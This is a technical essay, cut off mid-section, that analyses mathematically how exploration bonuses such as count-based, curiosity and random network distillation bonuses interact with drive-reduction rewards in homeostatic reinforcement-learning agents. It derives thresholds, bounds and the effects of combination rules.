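# Adding exploration bonuses to homeostatic reinforcement-learning agents

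## Homeostatic reward, exploration bonuses and the question of combining them

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a method for building artificial agents and modelling animals in which the agent earns reward by moving an internal variable, such as energy level or body temperature, closer to a target value. This limits how much reward the agent can earn. Once its energy reaches the target, more food earns no reward or even a penalty. Exploration bonuses, which come from a different area of reinforcement learning, are extra rewards for novelty, surprise or learning. The usual ones reward the agent whether or not it needs anything, and some never run out.

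The effect of adding such a bonus to a homeostatic agent is not obvious. The agent might find food sooner and then settle down, keep exploring after it has eaten enough, or explore while it starves. Few studies have tested this directly, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics, small simulations, deep-learning experiments on related questions, and studies of people and animals.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and learning means finding a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards. If a task has no end, designers discount that sum by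 multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The setup doesn't specify where the reward comes from, and usually the designer defines it.

### A reward made out of needs

A simple homeostatic agent has one internal variable, energy, which should stay at a setpoint of 10. Its drive, D, is zero at the setpoint and grows with the distance from it. The simplest choice for D is the distance itself, so an agent with 6 units of energy has a drive of 4. The reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. A meal worth 3 units reduces the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. A second such meal takes energy to 12, which overshoots the setpoint and raises the drive from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1. If energy also falls by one unit per step, each unit lost below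 the setpoint gives a reward of −1, and the next meal only offsets those losses.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea its general form. They built on the drive-reduction theory of the psychologist Clark Hull, which later critics attacked on several grounds. For an agent with internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, and setpoints s₁, s₂ and so on, their drive is

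D = ( Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where n and m are free parameters. With n = m = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance, as Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, an earlier paper, point out. An agent short of 3 units of food and 4 of water then has a drive of 5. Drinking 4 units leaves a drive of 3 and earns 2. The same drink would have earned 4 had the agent not been hungry, so one need lowers the value of satisfying another, and Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern. If n is larger than m and both exceed 1, the formula also makes food worth more to a hungrier agent, and it makes the agent averse to risk, because one large deviation costs more than several small ones.

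Their main result concerns what an agent with this reward ends up doing. Suppose the drive runs through the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. The discounted return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive, so it can raise its return only by shrinking the second bracket, which is the discounted sum of its future deviations. For any γ below 1, maximizing reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing discounted deviation. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, and the same algebra holds for endless paths if the drive is bounded.

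Suppose γ = 0.9, the drive D is 4 and a full meal is within reach. Eating now earns 4, and eating one step later earns 3.6. By spending one more step at that drive, the agent loses 0.4, which is D multiplied by the factor (1 − γ). This loss, here called the deviation cost, falls to 0.04 at γ = 0.99, a hundredth of the drive.

At γ = 1, the penalty for straying from the setpoint vanishes because the return depends only on the drive at the start and at the end. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points. If height counts equally at every moment, every climb can cancel against a later descent, so the route doesn't affect the total. An undiscounted agent could let its energy sink almost to nothing, restore it, and score exactly as well as one that never left the setpoint. The agent therefore needs discounting to give it an incentive to stay healthy, whereas in most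 of reinforcement learning discounting looks like a technical convenience.

### Why such an agent might need a reason to explore

The equivalence describes the best policy but does not guarantee that a learner will find it. For example, the only rich source of food might lie behind a door. Opening the door changes no internal variable, so it earns no reward, and if walking there burns energy, the reward is slightly negative. The agent can learn that the door is worth opening only after it has gone through and eaten at least once. As Amin and colleagues describe more generally, an agent that visits only a small part of its world learns only about that part and makes poor decisions as a result.

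Hunger gives an agent some reason to explore, since a successful search would reduce its drive. Once the agent is sated, its drive is zero and any change in its internal state is for the worse, so the best it can do by its own reward is stay put. This is unfortunate, because the agent can explore most safely when it is sated.

The trade-off is harder when an agent has several needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a perspective article on the framework, give the example of an agent that has found water and must keep drinking there while it searches for food. They suggest using exploration rewards, which they regard as complementary to homeostatic ones, to improve exploration in homeostatic agents, but they report no experiment testing this. Keramati and Gutkin were more cautious. Their theory covers rewards that are tied to a regulatory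 system, such as food, and they left novelty-induced reward as an open challenge.

Agents can also explore without a bonus, since most learners take some random actions. Keramati and Gutkin show that this randomness has a safety benefit. An agent that starts out ignorant and chooses at random between raising and lowering its internal variable takes z steps in the same direction with probability 2⁻ᶻ, so it tends to turn back, and to learn that drifting away is punishing, long before it reaches a lethal extreme. For the same reason, random actions rarely lead to the food behind the door. If getting there takes ten correct choices in a row between two options, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

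### What the bonuses pay for

Exploration bonuses are usually added to the ordinary reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest form, in which the agent trains on r = e + i, where e is the ordinary reward and i is the bonus. In a homeostatic agent, e would be drive reduction.

The oldest kind of bonus counts visits. A state x that the agent has visited N(x) times pays

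i = β / √N(x)

with β setting the scale; some designers use 1/N instead. In a large world the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so raw counts are useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts, which they compute from how much a statistical model of the agent's observations raises its probability for x after one more sighting. They tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with 24 rooms on its first level in which most published agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames their agent learned to get through 15 rooms. Bonuses can plainly solve the door problem, at least in games.

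Prediction-error bonuses pay for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict what will follow from its action, and the reward is the size of the miss:

i = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) computes prediction error on features learned by a neural network instead of on raw observations. The error usually shrinks as the agent gathers experience, but not where the outcome is random. This leads to the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a screen of static because it can never learn to predict it.

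Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids this by changing what the agent has to predict. One neural network, f, receives random weights and never changes. A second network, g, learns to reproduce its output on whatever the agent sees, and the bonus is the remaining gap:

i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Because f always gives the same output for the same input, the predictor has a fixed target to learn, and its error shrinks on familiar observations. Agents trained on this bonus alone, without the game score, found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. However, they had no incentive to keep collecting objects once that became repetitive. *Self-supervised network distillation (2023)* counts the disappearance of the signal over time as a serious drawback of the method. For a homeostatic agent, this disappearance may be the method's main advantage.

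Learning progress pays for improvement. If e₀ is the error on some event before an observation and e₁ the error after it, then

i = e₀ − e₁

Static earns no reward on average under this formula, because the agent's prediction error on it never falls. The formula has the same form as drive reduction, with prediction error in place of the drive. The rewards for repeated observations of one event telescope when summed, so their total cannot exceed the agent's initial error, provided that forgetting is penalized as much as relearning is rewarded. Burda and colleagues report that such methods tend to require a lot of computation and be hard to scale, which may explain why bonuses that need less computation are more common.

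Information gain measures learning as a change in belief. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) as the measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another,

i = KL( belief after the observation ‖ belief before it )

*VIME* (2016) applies this to a learned model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models that predict which states occur, information gain is at most one over the pseudo-count, so it fades at least as fast as a 1/N bonus.

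In a finite, stable world, bonuses based on visit counts, random network distillation, learning progress and information gain all fade, at least in principle, while bonuses based on plain prediction error persist wherever there is noise. Implementation details can easily change this. For example, resetting the counts at the start of every episode makes a count-based bonus persist. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns to keep its scale steady, which could slow the fading in the reward the agent receives. If the world keeps producing new things, none of these bonuses will run out.

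A bonus that fades with each visit also need not run out, because its total can grow without limit. Over ten thousand visits to a single state, a bonus of 1/√N adds up to about 199 and a bonus of 1/N to about 10. Neither sum has a ceiling, though the 1/N sum grows very slowly. A faster fade would presumably suit a designer who cares about satiable behaviour, but Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal exploration. That guarantee requires a slower fade.

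A homeostatic agent's state includes its own internal variables, since the value of food depends on hunger. If the designer computes novelty over the whole state, an energy level the agent has never experienced counts as novel, so the agent receives a bonus the first few times it nearly starves. Random exploration tends to keep the agent away from those extremes.

### What there is to lose

Some researchers are drawn to homeostatic reward for safety reasons. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, which presents simple test environments for AI agents, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded objectives make optimization less risky. An agent with a target range has much less reason to go to extremes than one that can always score higher by getting more of something. Because it is penalized for excess as well as shortage, it learns that too much of a good thing lowers its score. Pihlakas adds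 that this arguably weakens Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how a trained agent will behave. The environments are designed partly to expose agents that maximize a homeostatic objective as if it had no upper limit. In one environment, the rewards for food and drink are bounded but the reward for gold coins is not, and Pihlakas warns against letting the potentially infinite score from gold swamp the rest. A persistent exploration bonus would likewise add a potentially unlimited reward to the bounded ones.

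"Bounded" has several meanings here, one of which is a bounded return. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) writes out the identity above for episodes of any length and shows that no policy can collect more drive-reduction reward than the agent's starting drive. The paper's agent begins with three needs at 0.5 each and a drive equal to the sum of their squares, so the ceiling is 0.75 however long the episode lasts. Any discounted sum of bounded rewards is also finite, but it can be much larger. A bonus of 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99 adds up to 10 over an endless run, more than thirteen times Metoyer's ceiling.

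An agent is setpoint-seeking if it brings its internal variables back to their setpoints and keeps them there. A bounded return does not guarantee this behaviour. The undiscounted agent on the hill walk has the same upper bound on its return as before, but it has no incentive to stay near the setpoint along the way.

A satiable agent has nothing more to gain by acting once all its needs are met. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations of thirsty animals, the agent stops working for water when it reaches the setpoint, because another drink would overshoot it. An agent whose energy drains will have to eat again later, but it loses nothing by resting between meals.

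An exploration bonus can preserve one of these properties while breaking another. Suppose the agent receives a bonus only once for each room in a building. Its total return is still bounded, though the bound is higher, and it is as satiable as before once it has visited every room, but it may let its energy run down while visiting them. Now suppose the bonus is small and persistent. The agent eats on time and keeps its energy at the setpoint, but it spends all its time between meals looking for something new and never rests. An experimenter who logged only the energy level would miss this problem. How far a bonus pulls the agent from its setpoint depends largely on the size of the bonus relative to the deviation penalty, (1 − γ)D, whereas a bonus of almost any size can make the agent insatiable.

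## How large a bonus must be to outweigh a drive: mathematical analysis

An exploration bonus and the deviation cost, (1 − γ)D, are both amounts per step, so it is possible to compare them directly. Let bₜ be the bonus an agent earns on the step that takes its drive from Dₜ to Dₜ₊₁. Its reward on that step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ + bₜ. In the discounted sum of these rewards, the drives combine just as they do without a bonus, which gives

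return = D₀ + Σₜ γᵗ [ bₜ − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁ ]

When every bonus is zero, this is the telescoping identity that Keramati and Gutkin proved. The version with a bonus is a short extension of their proof. It is not a published result, and neither are the examples and bounds below unless a source is named. The algebra assumes that the drive has an upper limit and that the agent discounts both kinds of reward at the same rate. It describes the best policy, which a trained agent may not find, and it leaves out death until the end.

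A step adds to the return if its bonus exceeds (1 − γ)D, where γ is the discount factor and D is the drive after the step. If the designer multiplies the drive-reduction reward by α, this threshold becomes α(1 − γ)D, so for a given D and γ, only the ratio of the bonus to α matters.

Metoyer gives the exact identity for an episode that stops after T steps. Without a bonus it is

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) D_T

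The last drive has full weight instead of the fraction (1 − γ). This equals the total discounted penalty for staying at that drive forever, since (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1. An agent that knows when its episode ends therefore has a strong incentive to eat just before the end, even if the penalty for hunger was small until then.

The size of the bonus needed to outweigh a drive also depends on the length of a step. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, proved a continuous-time version of the identity, in which the deviation penalty per unit of time is −ln(γ) times D. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01005 D, almost the same as before. If a designer splits every step into ten shorter ones, γ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep the agent equally patient in real time, and the deviation penalty per step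 falls to a tenth. A bonus that the agent collects at every step stays the same size unless the designer rescales it, so shortening the steps can make the agent neglect its needs.

### An agent with two places to be

This example uses a world with two places, one step apart. At home the drive is 0 and nothing is new. At the frontier the drive is 1, and every step that ends there gives the agent a bonus b, which never fades.

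An agent at the frontier can go home, which earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. If it stays for good, its drive never changes and it earns

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

Staying away from home is better if the bonus b is larger than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The threshold is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9. An agent that starts at home faces the same threshold, because leaving gives a reward of −1 and bonuses that total b/(1 − γ) after discounting.

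A small bonus can outweigh a drive because the agent receives the bonus at every step but is rewarded only once for relieving the drive. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step, continued indefinitely, has the same discounted value as a single immediate reward of 1. Designers usually raise γ to make an agent plan further ahead, but here that also increases the total value of the bonus, so a smaller bonus per step is enough to outweigh hunger.

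The agent's behaviour changes abruptly in this example. With a bonus of 0.009 it behaves as if there were no bonus, and with a bonus of 0.011 it stays hungry forever, for a total gain of 0.1. A designer who raised the bonus gradually would see no warning before the switch. Real learners are less predictable. When Metoyer lowered γ in trained agents, their behaviour did not change in the way a closed-form index predicted, so the thresholds are best read as describing an agent's incentives rather than what it will learn to do.

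When the two places are far apart, the bonus needed depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the walk between them takes 50 steps, during which the drive is 1 and there is no bonus. An agent at the frontier has to wait for relief, whose discounted value falls to 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, so it stays if b exceeds 0.0061. An agent at home would be penalized for hunger before it received any bonuses, so it leaves only if b exceeds 0.0164. Between those values, the agent stays where it started, so two identical agents with identical rewards could end up with one permanently fed and the other permanently hungry.

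### Eating and going out again

The two-place world is harsh in that the agent cannot eat and then explore while sated. Suppose instead that it leaves home with a drive of 0, and that the drive grows by 0.1 with each step away. The agent can return from anywhere in one step, which resets the drive to 0 but earns no bonus. Let b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99.

The deviation penalty overtakes the bonus when the drive reaches b/(1 − γ), which is 5, so the agent will tolerate no more hunger than that. It does best to turn back much earlier, after nine steps, when the drive is only 0.9, because eating forgoes one step's bonus but reduces the penalty on every later step. Quadrupling the bonus to 0.2 lengthens the best trip to twenty steps, so the drive peaks at 2.

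This agent stays fairly close to its setpoint but never settles, whereas without the bonus it would stay at home.

How large the bonus must be also depends on the shape of the drive. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes the usual drive from one that counts only shortages. Under a shortage-only drive, a sated agent has no reason to return to the edge of hunger. With a bonus, it could eat 5 units more than it needs and then explore for 50 steps without any penalty for deviation. Under the usual drive, that surplus would itself be a deviation of 5.

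Some bonuses are attached to the meal rather than the place. Keramati and Gutkin analyse this case as a model of very palatable food, which earns an extra reward T however hungry the agent is. They show that if the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and a meal adds K units, the extra reward is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K). For example, if a meal adds 1 unit and T is 0.5, the agent behaves as if its setpoint were 0.25 units higher.

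That result has no factor of (1 − γ) because of the telescoping identity. One additional meal gives the agent the bonus T once but leaves it at a higher level that persists. A lasting increase in drive reduces the discounted return by the full increase, so the agent compares T with the full drive. At γ = 0.99, a one-off bonus has to be about a hundred times larger than a persistent one to justify the same lasting deviation.

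### What happens without discounting

At γ = 1 the deviation cost is zero. Over an episode of T steps the return reduces to

return = D₀ − D_T + (sum of all bonuses)

Only the final drive counts, so any positive bonus outweighs hunger at every earlier step. In the two-place world, with a bonus of 0.001 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the best policy is to spend 999 steps at the frontier and go home on the last one, because the relief of 1 exceeds the final bonus of 0.001. An experimenter who measured the drive only at the end of the episode would see perfect homeostasis.

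Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, describes the same cancellation more generally. Without discounting, a reward equal to the change in some function of the state sums to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. Such a reward can speed up learning without distorting the values that the agent finally learns. When all of an agent's reward has this form, as in an undiscounted homeostatic agent, there is no other reward to counteract a bonus.

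### Paying for the level of the drive

A designer can also penalize the agent for its drive after each step, with a reward of −Dₜ₊₁ instead of Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. If S is the discounted sum of later drives, D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …, the first reward gives a return of −S and the second gives D₀ − (1 − γ)S. For any γ below 1, both returns are largest when S is smallest, so the two rewards have the same best policy.

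The level and difference rewards stop being equivalent when the agent also receives a bonus b. Under the level reward, the agent earns b − 1 per step at the frontier and 0 at home, so the bonus must exceed 1 to keep it at the frontier, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is a hundred times the one under the difference reward. If a bonus of 0.05 is added to two agents that otherwise behave identically, only the one with the difference reward will stay at the frontier and go hungry.

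A small rearrangement shows where the strength went:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The discounted sum of the first bracket is D₀ whatever the agent does, so the bracket cannot affect the best policy. It does help the agent learn, by giving immediate feedback about whether it is getting closer to the setpoint. Researchers call this kind of term potential-based shaping, and Yoshida and colleagues mention the connection between homeostatic reward and shaping. The second part is the level reward multiplied by (1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, drive-reduction reward is therefore a shaping term plus the level reward at one hundredth of its strength.

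*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared the homeostatic rewards from earlier studies in agents that had to learn motor control. The difference form performed best, which suggests that its hint is useful. This ranking does not show which form better withstands a bonus, and the algebra favours the level form in that case.

Multiplying the difference reward by 1/(1 − γ) may restore its strength while keeping the hint. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated four-legged animal trained to balance two nutrients. Its reward was 100 times the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for posture and effort. If γ is 0.99, the factor of 100 cancels the (1 − γ), and a bonus would have to exceed the whole drive. The study gave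 its agents no exploration bonus, so it did not test this.

A bonus coefficient means little on its own, because the threshold for outweighing a drive scales with the drive reward. For a drive of 1 under the plain difference reward at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 is five times the threshold. If the designer multiplies that reward by 100, the same bonus is a twentieth of the threshold.

### Bonuses that fade

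A fading bonus outweighs the drive only for a while. Let the frontier pay β/√N on the Nth visit, counting each step there as a visit. The agent should stay as long as the next payment exceeds the deviation cost, and since payments only shrink, it has no reason to return after it leaves. It goes home when β/√N falls to (1 − γ)D, which happens at

N = ( β / ((1 − γ)D) )²

With D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent stays hungry for about 100 visits if β = 0.1 and about 10,000 if β = 1. The number of visits scales with the square of β/(1 − γ), so a tenfold increase in β or a tenfold reduction in 1 − γ multiplies it by a hundred.

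| Discount factor | Persistent bonus needed, difference reward | Persistent bonus needed, level reward | Visits before going home, β = 0.1 | Visits before going home, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last two columns use the difference reward, and D is 1 throughout. A bonus of β/N would fade much sooner. At γ = 0.99, the agent would go home after about 10 visits if β = 0.1 and after about 100 if β = 1.

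For a simulated robot that trains for millions of steps, 10,000 hungry steps might be a brief phase. But an animal might starve before the bonus faded, and a robot whose battery lasts a thousand steps would run out of power first.

The calculation also assumes that the frontier is a single place, which understates how long the bonus can outweigh the drive. If the frontier has 1,000 rooms with separate counts and the drive is 1 in all of them, the agent can always move to the room it has visited least. At β = 0.1, it then takes about 100,000 steps before the bonus is too small to outweigh the drive in every room. If the counts also distinguish 20 energy levels, there are 20,000 combinations of room and energy level, so the bonus could last even longer. In any world with more states than the agent can visit in its lifetime, the agent will not run out of new states, so the bonus will persist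 even though it fades with repeated visits to the same state.

Resetting the counts has a similar effect. In the two-place world with β = 0.1, if each episode lasts 80 steps and the counts restart from zero each time, the bonus never falls below 0.011. The agent therefore stays hungry until the last step of every episode, no matter how many episodes it has completed.

Such bonuses can still be harmless if they are small. Metoyer used one that resets every episode, with β = 0.001, in agents without a drive. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of that size outweighs the deviation cost on a first visit only if the drive is below 0.1, and on later visits the drive must be even lower.

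### A bound for any bonus

These examples all depend on a particular layout, but a weaker result holds for any environment. Suppose that bonuses are never negative and that no policy can collect more than B in discounted bonuses. Let π₀ be the best policy without the bonus and π the best policy with it. Let S(π) be the discounted sum of later drives under π, and G(π) the discounted sum of its bonuses.

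Since π is the best policy when the bonus is present, it does at least as well as π₀:

G(π) − (1 − γ)S(π) ≥ G(π₀) − (1 − γ)S(π₀)

Moving the drives to one side and the bonuses to the other gives

S(π) − S(π₀) ≤ [ G(π) − G(π₀) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ B / (1 − γ)

The left side is the extra discounted deviation that the bonus causes. If B is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, this deviation is at most 5, equivalent to roughly five steps at a drive of 1, starting now. The middle expression depends only on how much the bonus differs between policies, so a policy-invariant bonus causes no extra deviation. Under the level reward, the same argument gives a bound of B, which is a hundred times tighter when γ is 0.99.

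If the drive has a maximum, the bound becomes uninformative once B reaches it. The worst possible value of S is the maximum drive divided by (1 − γ), so the bound then allows permanent deprivation at the worst level. The fading bonus from the previous example already exceeds this threshold. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bonuses at a single frontier have a discounted total of about 1.64, while the maximum drive is 1. The bound on extra deviation is therefore 164, though the worst possible value of S is 100. For an agent that goes home after 100 visits, the actual extra deviation is about 63.

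Discounting also gives little weight to late deviations. A drive of 1 that begins 300 steps from now and never ends adds only 4.9 to the total deviation, so a limit of 5 would allow it. But the best policy remains best from every later state, so the bound applies again at each step, using the bonuses still available. Suppose a building has 50 rooms, and each gives a bonus of 0.01 on the first visit and nothing after that. At the start, B is at most 0.5, which allows an extra deviation of 50. The limit falls to 5 when five rooms are left and to zero when none are. From then on, the agent keeps to its setpoint as well as it would have without the bonus, starting from the same state. With a persistent bonus, the limit never shrinks because the remaining total doesn't.

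### When the agent can die

So far the agent could starve forever, but in more realistic models it can die. Laurencon and colleagues put bounds on every internal variable, and the agent can die if a variable crosses them. In the nutrition study by Yoshida and colleagues, an episode ends in death when either nutrient goes more than 1 unit above or below its setpoint.

Death gives the agent a further reason to eat, because a dead agent collects no more bonuses. In the two-place world, suppose that at each step at the frontier the agent collects its bonus and then dies with probability p, and that death itself leaves the drive unchanged. Staying is then worth b / (1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.02, the threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. This protects the agent only a little, because it must stop exploring to go home to safety.

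The result changes if the agent can eat and then go on exploring. Suppose it is hungry, with a drive of 1, and one step spent on a meal would remove both the hunger and the danger for good. If it never eats, its return is b / (1 − γ(1 − p)), as before. If it eats first, it gains 1 in relief, misses one bonus and then explores safely, for a return of

1 + γb / (1 − γ)

Without a risk of death, the agent skips the meal if b is above 1. With a risk p per step, the agent also loses more by dying early if the bonus is larger. Setting the two returns equal gives a threshold of p = ((1 − γ)/γ)², which is about 1 in 10,000 per step at γ = 0.99. Above this threshold, eating first is better for every b, because a larger bonus raises the value of staying alive by more than it raises the loss from stopping to eat. An agent with a persistent bonus and no drive would eat for the same reason.

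A fading bonus provides less of this protection. The future bonuses that the agent would lose by dying are worth less than if the bonus stayed at its current level, so the agent has less to lose by taking a risk now. A persistent bonus can therefore be better for survival, although fading is what makes an agent satiable.

The form of the homeostatic reward also matters. Under the level reward, every hungry step is punished, and death ends the punishment. An agent that can never get its drive below 1 has a return of at most −100 at γ = 0.99. Dying at once with a final drive of 2 and no further penalty would give a return of −2, so death is the better policy. A persistent bonus slightly above 1 per step would reverse this, because each step spent alive at a drive of 1 would then have a positive reward. The difference reward avoids this problem because it counts the final drive as if the agent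 had to keep it forever, so dying at a drive of 2 is worse than living on at a drive of 1. However, if the program resets the internal state before it computes the last reward, the drop in drive counts as a large reward for dying. Metoyer computes the reward before the reset, which avoids the error.

An agent that eats in order to keep exploring has a reason to avoid death, but not necessarily to stay at its setpoint. If the risk of death begins only when energy falls below 2 units, the prospect of future bonuses gives the agent no reason to keep its energy at a setpoint of 10. That prospect also gives it no reason to meet needs that are uncomfortable but never lethal when unmet, so for these the agent still weighs the bonus against only the penalty for deviation.

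## Rules for combining a bonus with a drive, and what each preserves

Besides adding the bonus to the drive reward, a designer can phase the bonus out, cap it, withhold it from a hungry agent, limit how hungry the agent may get, subtract the bonus from later rewards, or leave exploration to a separate policy. Most of these rules come from work on agents with ordinary task rewards. Their effects on a drive follow from their formulas but are largely untested. The analysis below assumes that the bonus persists, except where it mentions fading, because a bonus that runs out makes most of the rules look better than they are.

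### A fixed weighted sum

The agent trains on

r = α(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) + βbₜ

where D is the drive, b is the bonus, and the weights α and β never change. A persistent bonus outweighs the deviation cost at every drive below

D = βb / ( α(1 − γ) )

so halving β halves the hunger that the agent will tolerate for one more bonus. A small enough β keeps it close to its setpoint, but no positive β makes it satiable if it can explore without getting hungry.

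When a bonus distracts an agent, designers often lower its weight, β, until the distraction stops. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) argue that this can make the bonus less useful and doesn't in general guarantee that the best policy stays best. They make the same criticism of a method by Chen and colleagues that tunes the weight automatically, raising it where exploration helps and lowering it elsewhere. In a homeostatic agent, the safe weight also depends on γ, the length of a step and the distance to food, so a weight that works in one world may be too high in another.

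### A weight that falls to zero

Here the agent trains on

r = (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) + ζbₜ

where ζ starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The schedule comes from policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced for agents that receive advice of unknown quality. PIES keeps the two signals apart. The agent learns values from the task reward, and the advice biases its choice of action with weight ζ. When ζ reaches zero, the agent acts on the task values alone. In the paper's tests it found the optimal policy even when the advice was bad.

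A homeostatic agent can regain setpoint-seeking and satiability at different times. Suppose the designer adds the weighted bonus directly to the reward, with b = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and C = 1,000. In the two-place world, where the frontier has a drive of 1, the weighted bonus must exceed 0.01 to keep the agent there. Staying hungry is therefore the best policy until ζ falls to 0.2, which takes 800 episodes. If the agent can also find something new without getting hungry, it still has a reason to explore during the remaining 200 episodes.

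The schedule does not depend on what the agent has learned. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes PIES for this, because under a fixed schedule the agent can waste effort on bad advice and lose good advice too early. If ζ reaches zero before the agent has found the food behind the door, the agent goes back to relying on hunger and random actions.

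*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared several schedules for the bonus's weight while training a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 48.2 with no bonus, 48.2 with a bonus that never decayed, 48.7 with a linear decay, 49.7 with a cosine decay, and 50.6 with a staircase, which holds the weight high and then drops it abruptly. The differences are small, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that removing the bonus matters and that removing it too gradually loses some of its benefit. A staircase would be harder on a homeostatic agent, because any neglect of its needs would continue at full strength until the drop.

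The rule also assumes that training ends. Many homeostatic agents are meant to learn throughout their lives, and if the food moves after ζ has reached zero, nothing turns the bonus back on.

### A cap at a fraction of the main reward

CDE stands for curiosity-driven exploration. The main reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bonus B is the average negative log-probability of the words in the model's answer, so it is larger for answers that the model was unlikely to give. The combined reward is

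r̃ = r + ω min( |r|/κ, cB )

where c sets the scale of the bonus, κ is 3 and ω is a weight that decays by the staircase schedule. With ω at 1, an unusual correct answer earns at most 4/3, and an unusual wrong answer still loses at least 2/3. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap so that the model could not profit from being surprising and wrong. Since |r| is always 1, the cap in CDE itself never changes.

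In a homeostatic agent the main reward varies, so the cap varies with it. The effect is clearest under the level reward, −D, where the cap is D/3 and allows exploration only when the agent is in need. At the setpoint the cap is zero and the agent earns nothing for novelty. At a drive of 3 it can earn up to 1 per step, which offsets part of the penalty for hunger.

Both properties survive in this case. However novel the world is, the bonus cancels at most a third of the penalty. If S is the discounted sum of later drives, π the best policy with the capped bonus and π₀ the best without it, then

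(2/3) S(π) ≤ S(π₀)

The left side is the smallest net penalty that π could have, and π must do at least as well as π₀, whose net penalty is at most S(π₀). The bonus can therefore raise the total deviation by at most half. If the agent is at its setpoint and can stay there, S(π₀) is zero, so S(π) is zero too.

The price is bad timing, because the agent looks for new food sources only when it is already hungry.

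The cap works much less well with drive-reduction reward. That reward is zero whenever the drive doesn't change, so an agent stuck at a constant drive of 5 gets no bonus for searching, just like a sated one. The formula also uses the absolute value of r, so the cap allows a bonus when the drive rises as well as when it falls. In the two-place world, walking to the frontier gives a reward of −1, and walking home gives +1 a step later. At γ = 0.99, the round trip has a return of −0.01 without a bonus. With a large enough bonus at the frontier, the cap allows 1/3 on the way out, which raises the return to about 0.32. The agent can then alternate between hunger and relief forever, which is a case of farming, or repeating an event only because each repeat adds reward.

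One possible fix comes from another version of CDE, which caps the bonus at a third of the size of the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do. Under the best policy, leaving home in the two-place world has an advantage of −0.01, so the cap is about 0.003 and leaving still looks like a mistake. If advantages were exact, every inferior action would stay inferior, but trained agents only have estimates, and an error of 0.01 is easy to make.

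### A bonus only while the drive is low

A designer who wants the agent to explore when it is well fed can do the reverse and pay the bonus only below some threshold θ:

r = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ + bₜ if Dₜ₊₁ < θ
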